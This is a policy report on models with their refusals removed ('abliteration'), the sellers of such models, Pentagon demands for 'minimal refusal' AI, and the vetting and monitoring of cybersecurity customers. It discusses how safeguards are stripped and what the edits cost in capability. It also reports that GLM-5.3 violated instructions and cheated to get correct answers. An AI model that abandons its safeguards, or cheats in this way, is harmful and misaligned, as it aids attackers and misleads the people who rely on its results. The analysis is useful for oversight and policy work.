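Young's results on 350 harmless prompts are more relevant to companies that complain about needless refusals. Abliteration significantly reduced refusals of these prompts in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the failed Gemma edit.

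### What happens to the model's abilities?

Removing a model's refusals usually does little harm to its other abilities. Anthropic saw no drop on science questions after abliterating GLM-5.3, Vonk reports. Young scored each edited model on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing code. Across the 42 models, changes in the average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. These results fit the view that refusals are a thin layer over abilities the model already has.

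Some edits lowered benchmark scores substantially, though. Young also tried a corrected form of one method, which removed more refusals. On Gemma-4-31B, it roughly halved the refusals left by the uncorrected method, but the average benchmark score fell by 21.4 points and the score on one coding test fell by 53 points. The same correction lowered an older OLMo model's average score by 8.1 points.

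Averages can also hide a loss in the skill the customer is paying for. Another edited OLMo model stayed within the normal range overall but lost 13.2 points on a coding test. A security company would care far more about that loss than about an unchanged general knowledge score.

Suppressing refusals may reduce accuracy more in models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four such models on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning questions, before and after an edit that suppressed refusals. All but two scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. A drop in that range would take a model from 60 correct answers out of 100 to between 42 and 57.

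*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) suggests this might happen because a mathematics problem needs a chain of exact steps, so a small disturbance early on can spoil everything after it. The same should be true of an agent that tests a network through a long series of steps. Because editing methods have improved since 2025, these results are more a reason to test a product on long tasks than to predict that it will fail them.

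Removing a model's refusals may also shift its judgement on unrelated matters. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared the bets that original and abliterated versions of Gemma and Qwen models made on a market from identical evidence. The abliterated versions bet on the upside 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. None of the models did better than a coin flip, so the experiment doesn't show that abliteration made their forecasts worse. The shift may not carry over to security work, but a team that asks a model how serious an intrusion is would want to know whether abliteration has made its answers more optimistic.

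A model can also comply much more often without getting much better at the job. Young cites an earlier experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. For a customer who wants working exploits, the choice of underlying model probably matters more than removing its refusals.

### Sellers' scores and independent ones

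Abliteration.ai says its edit left GLM-5.3's skills unchanged. Anthropic's test makes this plausible, but the supporting result is on science questions, not hacking. Anthropic also tested a copy it had edited itself, which may differ from the product on sale.

Customers also have to judge claims about the underlying model, and the scores for GLM-5.3 show how confusing these can be. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Three organisations have published results for GLM-5.3:

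| Tester | GLM-5.3 | US model in the comparison | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, the developer | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) | Z.AI's own reported score |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) | Best of three attempts, with partial credit |
| Anthropic | 12% (50 of 410 attempts) | 14% (56 of 410, Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete exploits only |

GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to its American rival in Anthropic's results but well behind in CAISI's. Their different methods help reconcile the two. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced five months earlier. CAISI used the best US score and concluded that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on a combined measure of hacking skill, Vonk reports. Both tested the US models with their safeguards off, so the scores overstate the help an ordinary customer of those models would get.

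The developer's own results need the most care because nobody had independently verified them, according to Baptista and Chen, two journalists who covered the release. Z.AI also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. A seller of an abliterated GLM-5.3 could quote that score, leave out ExploitBench, and truthfully say its product's base model had beaten Anthropic's best model.

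A model with a high score can also behave badly. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could succeed at multi-stage attacks, but that it violated instructions and sometimes cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Removing refusals is unlikely to fix this behaviour, which is a serious fault in a penetration-testing tool because the tester has usually promised the client to stay within agreed limits.

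### What else could a legitimate buyer use?

A developer access programme offers the strongest models. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed, available only to vetted organisations. According to SecureWorld, roughly 200 organisations used its predecessor, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defenders. By late May 2026, SecureWorld reports, they had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

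These programmes suit planned work better than emergencies. A company has to apply in advance, and its data goes to the developer's servers. It may also lose access for reasons outside its control. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forlini reports that Fable was off the market for most of that month. OpenAI ended its account of the Hugging Face incident, in which its own models carried out the attack, by inviting defenders to apply for trusted access. That is reasonable advice, but it also promotes OpenAI's product.

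An unmodified open-weight model is probably the best default for analysing attacks and handling confidential data. The company can run it privately, and nobody can withdraw it. These models are also getting closer to the best closed ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap in hacking skills of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and has since found a smaller gap.

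The main obstacle is the hardware, which a small firm would have to rent. Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters open models aren't "magically cheap", because they run on the same hardware as other models. Brockman sells the competing product, but his point holds for a company that would leave expensive machines idle most of the week.

Fine-tuning a model for one task makes more sense for steady, specialised work. A platform that needs labelled examples of abuse can train a model on the kinds of messages its moderators see, which should produce more realistic examples than a general model with its refusals removed. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, as it did for Kindo's WhiteRabbitNeo. But the company needs good training data and people who can test the result, and the training may weaken refusals it wanted to keep.

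Guardrail-free models therefore have a real but fairly narrow use in producing harmful text in bulk and in attacking one's own AI systems with prompts that an ordinary model won't write. A company with suitable hardware can download such a model for free, or edit one at roughly the cost Anthropic estimated. A company without the hardware may find it easier to pay a host, but it then has to send its prompts to that host. This is tolerable if the prompts contain made-up insults, but risky if they list unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's network.

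## What have governments asked AI companies for?

The clearest written request for a model that rarely refuses comes from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In September 2026, The Intercept published details of the department's contracts with AI companies, which it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One document lists models with "minimal refusal rates" among what OpenAI was to deliver. OpenAI says it rejected that wording.

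The Pentagon's deals with AI companies have a lot in common with private restricted distribution, but they don't count as it because the sellers are the models' own developers. In an ordinary developer access programme, the developer writes the rules and every applicant accepts them, whereas the Pentagon negotiates with each company separately and tries to set the limits itself. Its contracts are better evidence of what a government customer wants than the sales pages of companies like Abliteration.ai.

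### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, and to advise the department on its AI strategy.

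The request to OpenAI appears in an amended version of its agreement, numbered P00003. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't quantify "minimal" or specify which requests the models should accept. The Intercept notes that the public version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, which an air force may lawfully need to do.

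On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document recording their agreement to a version of P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, not drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed contract.

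Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that answer and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested the document might be a draft but wasn't sure. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

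OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the language in an earlier draft but agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI signed another version on 27 February, which extended the deal to the military's classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government has blacked out all the text under that heading, as well as a whole section called "System Oversight".

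### What the record establishes

The Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. OpenAI's denial confirms the request, since the company says it received the language and turned it down.

It is much less clear what OpenAI agreed to. Its account is plausible, because a draft and a final contract can have the same version number, and the signatures of 6 February don't reveal which text the two sides had in front of them. OpenAI would also have taken a considerable risk by lying while a lawsuit might still bring out the signed version. On the other hand, the government's lawyer first confirmed the clause, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept a final text that would settle the matter. (The Intercept is not a neutral party, as it sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024, but it discloses this and reports the denials in full.)

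Both denials also concern only a particular phrase, and a contract could describe a similar product in other words. The heading in the 27 February version suggests that OpenAI still agreed to refine something called Mission Models.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is broader, and states that the company is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI says it supplies the models only through the cloud, behind safeguards it runs itself, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will help oversee their use. If that is accurate, the Pentagon did not get a guardrail-free model for its classified networks. But OpenAI could train a model to accept nearly all military requests and still truthfully say that the model had safety training and ran behind filters. The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI has trained such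 a model.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards of any kind. That may have been the intention, but the phrase refers only to refusals. A customer could want a model that rarely refuses and still accept monitoring of its users.

### Permitted uses and trained refusals

The Pentagon has also asked for contracts that allow "all lawful uses" of a model. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put such a term into every contract for AI services. This is different from asking for fewer refusals, because a contract's permitted uses are promises between two organisations, while refusals are trained into the model's weights. Either can change without the other, so a model may decline a question that the contract allows a soldier to ask, or answer one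 that the contract forbids.

*How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" term and also removed some restrictions from their models. This claim is thinly documented, since the article doesn't say which restrictions they removed or who said so, and neither company responded to requests for comment.

OpenAI accepted the same term for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. But according to Albergotti, it supplied the ChatGPT that everyone else uses. The standard guardrails stayed on, so the model could still refuse requests.

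The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers that the Pentagon had used since March 2025. Anthropic's contract terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company couldn't enforce either ban technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

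| Arrangement | Uses the contract permits | Guardrails on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Google and xAI | All lawful uses | Fewer than usual, according to Albergotti |
| OpenAI on GenAI.mil | All lawful uses | Same as public ChatGPT |
| OpenAI on classified networks | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI's own safeguards, by its account; the text on Mission Models is secret |
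| Anthropic's Claude Gov | Broad military and intelligence use, except for the two bans | Specially tailored models, with monitoring that can't intervene |

Apart from the two bans, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon weren't especially strict. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, which its ordinary usage policy restricts. When OpenAI announced its deal, it said other developers had reduced or removed guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was competing for the same work, but its claim roughly fits the court's description of Claude Gov.

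A government may care about a model's refusals even when it has no dispute over the contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A developer can therefore loosen a model's restrictions for a customer it knows, so the customer doesn't need to find a guardrail-free model.

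### How much does "all lawful purposes" rule out?

OpenAI has published part of its contract for classified networks, and the wording gives the Pentagon broad discretion. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, but this restriction doesn't apply where none of them requires it.

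OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published extract clearly supports this for one directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but it refers to "Department policy" generally, without a date. OpenAI's better argument is that the deal only covers use through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself.

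The clauses on surveillance changed within days. The first version restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information", and Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* explains that this would have left out location and browsing data bought from brokers. The public had seen some of the contract, and the backlash led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask the Pentagon to rework it. The new wording covers purchased data, and the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

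### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions before Claude could go on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance.

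Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

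Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and OpenAI signed its classified deal. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. But on 4 March, the Pentagon official leading the talks emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here".

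Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. It also found that Anthropic didn't fit the relevant law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

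On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says the court decided this case under a broader 2018 law. The majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

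Under this reasoning, a guardrail that a developer trains into a model can be a security risk, at least when the government wants the function that the guardrail blocks. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered intentional subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about the uncertainty that the ruling creates for contractors.

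Both rulings stand for now. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

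The Pentagon has other suppliers, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all reached agreements for its classified networks. Because these leading developers are willing to accept its terms, it probably has little need to buy from a small company that removes refusals from open-weight models. A government that has less bargaining power, or that American developers won't serve, may find such a company more useful. This is a guess based on incentives, as there is no public record of a government signing that kind of contract.

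### Should the government decide which uses are lawful?

The strongest argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can restrain it, but the public has no such power over the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. Abliteration.ai similarly tells agencies that a vendor's content policy shouldn't replace their legal authority.

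Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it is worrying to let private corporations make wartime decisions that are ultimately the obligations of states. Amodei has also said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If the account is accurate, that arrangement would be a practical problem during a battle. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

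However, "lawful" is a weak standard when the law is out of date, as Amodei argued about surveillance. A model may also be too unreliable for a use that is lawful. A developer that has tested its model may know about failures that the customer doesn't, so there is a reasonable case for letting it refuse to support particular uses, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

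The accountability argument also depends on voters and legislators knowing what the government has bought, and in this case they know very little. The government has redacted what OpenAI agreed to deliver, how Mission Models should behave and how anyone will oversee the system. Even the Pentagon's lawyer gave contradictory answers about which text was final. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four developers' models before awarding the 2025 contracts, but didn't get a full answer.

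Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, says in George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026) that deals between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract". Some AI laws exempt defence altogether, which makes the contracts even more important. The parties can change a contract in a private email exchange, without the public debate a law receives in a legislature, and its terms may stay secret for years.

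Developers can't be relied on to fill this gap. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used Claude, and when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he didn't know. OpenAI says it can verify that the Pentagon respects its limits because it runs the filters itself. But outsiders can't check this, and a supplier has commercial reasons not to accuse its customer. Governments that bought spyware have abused it despite similar assurances about lawful use.

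Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could learn something from a list of the tasks a military model will perform. But without revealing any operation, the Pentagon could disclose whether it asked for a model that refuses fewer requests, roughly how far the supplier reduced refusals, and who reviews the model's use. It could also give Congress the full contracts in confidence.

Almost everything known about these requests came out through American lawsuits. Other governments may have asked developers for similar models under contracts that no court or disclosure law has made public, so the American record is a poor guide to how common such requests are.

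## How are customers vetted, and what can vetting catch?

A careful check can establish who a customer is and whether it does the kind of work it describes, but not what it will later do with the model. The developers of the leading closed models publish fairly detailed rules for approving security professionals, which are the best guide to what a full check involves. Abliteration.ai, the private seller with the most public documentation, skips most of the steps in a full check.

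In a full check, the seller first verifies the identity of the applicant, the organisation and its owners, and checks them against government sanctions lists. The seller then asks how the applicant plans to use the model and whether it has permission to test the systems it plans to attack. After approving a customer, the seller controls who can use the account, monitors how they use it, and periodically reviews whether the customer should keep access.

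### Identity, organisation and owners

Individuals who want OpenAI's looser cybersecurity access must show a government ID and pass a "know your customer" check, the kind banks run on new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In its guidance on a similar check for organisations, OpenAI says applicants can fail if their document is expired or altered, if they submit a scan instead of the original, or if their selfie doesn't match the photo. Anthropic also wants the physical document and may ask for a live selfie.

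An identity check ties the account to a real person, which stops crude impersonation and lets the seller recognise someone it has already banned. But a criminal with a genuine passport can pass the check as easily as anyone else.

Organisations that apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give a legal name, an address and a business registration number. These show that the company exists, but registering a company is cheap, so Anthropic asks for more from firms that want to do offensive work. A small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with recognised certificates, and provide a recent contract, test report or client reference. An established firm can instead show a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot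 usually isn't enough.

These requirements make it much harder to pose as a security firm, but they also exclude an honest firm that opened six months ago.

Ownership is harder to establish, because the person who signs the form may not control the company. Anthropic's published list of documents doesn't include the names of owners, though Anthropic may look them up. It says it also weighs the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities elsewhere or compel the organisation to share its access.

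Governments also publish sanctions lists of people and organisations that companies may not deal with. Checking names against these lists is quick and catches anyone who applies under a listed name. It misses new front companies and criminals whom no government has listed. OpenAI's public rules address sanctions mainly by having customers promise not to help sanctioned entities. The company probably screens applicants as well, but its public guidance on the programme doesn't describe how.

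Abliteration.ai does not check its customers' identities. According to famesystems, the company argues that identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and that access barriers could exclude smaller providers. The first argument is partly right, since an ID doesn't show what a customer intends to do. But without one, the seller has trouble telling a new customer from one it has already suspended.

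### Purpose and permission

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants to describe their security work, but almost anyone can write a plausible description. Abliteration.ai, arguing against mainstream filters, says that security firms "often use the same vocabulary as malicious actors". This is a fair complaint about filters, but it is also a reason to distrust a stated purpose, whether on an application form or in a prompt. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule does not catch people who hide their intent.

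An end-use statement, the customer's written promise about how it will use the product, is more useful as a contract than as evidence. OpenAI's terms for its security programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber and now Daybreak, appear in English on *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of its application page. The customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any material change. If it lies, OpenAI can end its access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims arising from misuse of its account, without the usual cap on its liability. A criminal behind a front company has very little to lose under these terms, unlike a security firm with assets and a reputation.

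An applicant can also be honest about its purpose and still not qualify. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because there is a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. OpenAI's terms for government customers rule out offensive operations. Abliteration.ai hopes to attract these buyers, so strict vetting by developers may send some lawful customers, as well as criminals, to private sellers.

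Permission is even harder to check. A penetration test differs from a break-in only in that the system's owner has consented, and the seller normally has no contact with that owner. Anthropic requires companies' and governments' own red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its published rules don't require them to submit each approval. A past contract or test report shows that a firm has done authorised work, but doesn't show that its next target has agreed.

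Anthropic asks applicants for its top tier to show that they are authorised to test the relevant type of system, such as a power grid. A stricter seller could ask for signed permission for every target and confirm it with the owner. That might be feasible for a seller with five large customers, but it would be slow for a testing firm that takes on a new client every week, and some of the firm's clients wouldn't want an AI company to know about the test.

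Abliteration's *LLMs for Security Teams* requires customers to have "explicit written authorization" for any system they target, but mentions no procedure for showing it to the company. Abliteration.ai says the product is for legitimate uses only and explains that it is "positioned for authorized internal workflows", which describes the company's marketing rather than a check on customers.

The Policy Gateway doesn't fill the gap in vetting. In a demonstration on Abliteration's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, a request to draft attack code "for our red team" goes through because it matches a policy for authorised testing. The customer wrote that policy, so the match shows only that the request meets the customer's own rules.

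### Who uses the account after approval

Approving an organisation does not establish who will use the model. When OpenAI introduced ID checks for organisations, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified the organisation but not each user. Litan thought the threat called for profiling users as well.

Anthropic handles the problem by tightening its limits on users as the permitted work becomes more dangerous:

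| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

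In the upper two tiers, a customer may add only members of the team it named in its application. Every account administrator counts towards the limit, and if the customer exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The customer must also attest that it carries out background checks and uses devices it controls. The attestation is the customer's own word, but a false one gives Anthropic grounds to act.

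OpenAI relies more on controlling the login. It requires individual members to have a physical security key, and it accepts requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses it has approved. These controls make a stolen password much less useful, but they can't detect an approved employee who misuses the model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to share or sell their access without written consent, but an approved customer can still leak or resell it.

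Security firms create a further problem because they work for clients the developer hasn't checked. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service such a firm offers. In the most common arrangement, the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work the staff have reviewed. As of early December 2026, Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for products that let a client prompt the model directly.

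The private market has nothing comparable that is publicly visible. When a service such as AllModels passes a request to one of several providers, it isn't clear which company, if any, is responsible for checking the customer.

Approval also goes out of date as staff leave, contracts end or a company changes hands. OpenAI gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet its security-key requirement or lose access, and those who later disable the required protections must reapply. That confirms that the account is secure, but not that its owner still does security work. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company's public guidance sets a routine date for approved customers to justify their access again.

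### Invitations and government lists

Anthropic invited organisations to join Project Glasswing instead of taking applications from strangers. The project began on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners in critical infrastructure, according to AppSec Santa (2026), and grew to roughly 200 organisations. A developer that invites large, well-known organisations has little doubt about who its customers are, but it still has to trust them to control their own staff. Invitations also leave out capable defenders the developer has never heard of.

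The Cyber Verification Program started as the more open alternative, with a first group of members that AppSec Santa called "still tiny" in May. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its highest tier, which gave them access to several newer models without a new application. The risk is probably small, given who the members are, but Anthropic had selected them to use just one model.

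The US government helped choose customers in June 2026. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had cleared. There were roughly 20, whom OpenAI didn't name, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Mythos 5 had been offline since the order two weeks earlier, and also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access for a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

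OpenAI said it shared names with the government and received feedback, but it is unclear how thorough this vetting was. Officials may have checked the names against intelligence on front companies, which a private seller couldn't do, or they may have briefly reviewed a list of famous firms and raised no objections.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was deciding who got access company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Roytburg and Nolan report similar complaints from other critics, who pointed to the lack of published criteria or any way to appeal. OpenAI had complied with the request but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

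Limiting access to 20 familiar companies probably lets in very few criminals, but it also excludes nearly every honest defender. Without criteria, those defenders can't know what evidence would have got them in. Daybreak applicants have a milder version of this problem because OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to bring stronger evidence.

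### What an imperfect check leaves behind

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* tells applicants that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A worked example shows what this could mean, using illustrative figures because the programmes' public rules don't include real error rates.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The check stops 8 of the 10 and turns away 99 of the 990 honest applicants.

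| Illustrative example | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Honest | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Total | 893 | 107 | 1,000 |

The check has reduced the malicious share from 1 in 100 applicants to about 1 in 447 customers. But it has also rejected about 12 honest applicants for every malicious one, and the two malicious customers who passed could still do a lot of damage.

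Suppose the seller responds with a stricter check that stops 9 of the 10 malicious applicants but turns away twice as many honest ones, 198 in all. That leaves one malicious customer among 793. The stricter check stops one more malicious applicant than the first, but it also turns away 99 more honest ones.

Even this may be optimistic, because the two malicious applicants who passed the first check presumably had the most convincing documents. An honest newcomer might well find it harder than they would to supply more.

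Monitoring works better here because honest and malicious customers use the product differently, even though their applications look much the same. Suppose the seller keeps its original check and monitors how its 893 customers use the model. It flags one of the two malicious customers and 1% of the honest ones, or about nine. A reviewer looks at these ten accounts, asks each customer who authorised the work, and closes the malicious account. One malicious customer remains, as with the stricter check, but the only burden on honest customers is that nine of them have to answer some questions. The stricter check would have refused 99 more honest applicants.

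The seller can also monitor customers every day, whereas it does the first check only once. If a customer who was honest in March sells access to a criminal in June, the seller may detect the sale through monitoring but can't learn of it from the March application form.

The result depends on the rates I assumed for monitoring, and real monitoring has weaknesses. It starts only once the customer has access, so a malicious customer may do the damage before anyone looks. The record of an attack on a server also looks the same whether or not the server's owner agreed to it. But the record identifies the server, so the reviewer can ask about it and test the customer's claim of permission much more easily.

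None of this helps a seller that delivers the weights, because it can't monitor how the model is used or take the file back. It has only the first check, so a very strict one may be justified even if it turns away honest customers.

The result also depends on what share of applicants are malicious. A seller that advertises a model with almost no refusals probably attracts more malicious applicants, including people whom the developers have rejected. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants were malicious and the check worked equally well, 20 of the 830 approved customers would be malicious, or about 1 in 42. A private seller would therefore need a better check than a developer's to end up with equally trustworthy customers, but the sellers with public sign-up pages have a weaker one.

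Developers' checks also fail in practice. In 2026, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts in Daybreak Blue (the lower of its two tiers), and apologised. It asked those customers to apply again, without promising to approve them. In its guidance, OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone misused them. OpenAI could remove access because it hosts the models.

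### Zero retention and monitoring

Misuse often becomes visible only across many requests, or when a victim complains weeks later. By then, a seller that promised zero retention has no stored requests to review.

Anthropic at first resolved the conflict by excluding customers who insisted on zero retention from its verification programme, as its *Cyber Use Case* stated in April 2026. By October, organisations that already had an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models could join with zero retention, while everyone else had to let Anthropic keep their data. The company is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the records in cloud infrastructure they control.

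Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic requires by default. As a result, only customers whom Anthropic has exempted from data retention can currently use the programme there. Anthropic is presumably relying on what it knows about those organisations.

OpenAI requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. This is probably the compromise it began previewing in August. If it works well, it eases the conflict between privacy and monitoring, though customers have to trust OpenAI's software to judge their requests.

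Abliteration.ai advertises zero retention, and did so again when it launched a cheaper model in October, as Wright reported. Its main argument is that storing nothing limits the damage if someone breaks into a logging system. This is a serious argument for penetration testers, because their prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet. A store of such prompts from hundreds of firms would be very attractive to an attacker.

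Abliteration.ai also warns customers that zero retention is different from a promise not to train on their data, because a service that makes only that promise may still store prompts to detect abuse. The warning is accurate, but it also means the company is advertising that it doesn't keep records that would help it find abusers.

The company still keeps usage records, partly to prevent fraud, according to Abliteration's *Data Handling*. From token counts and request times, it might notice a sudden jump in volume or a key that several people seem to be sharing. But it couldn't tell from these whether a customer had generated 10,000 phishing emails to send to victims or to train a spam filter. Customers can also ask the company to delete their account and billing records, although it may keep what the law requires.

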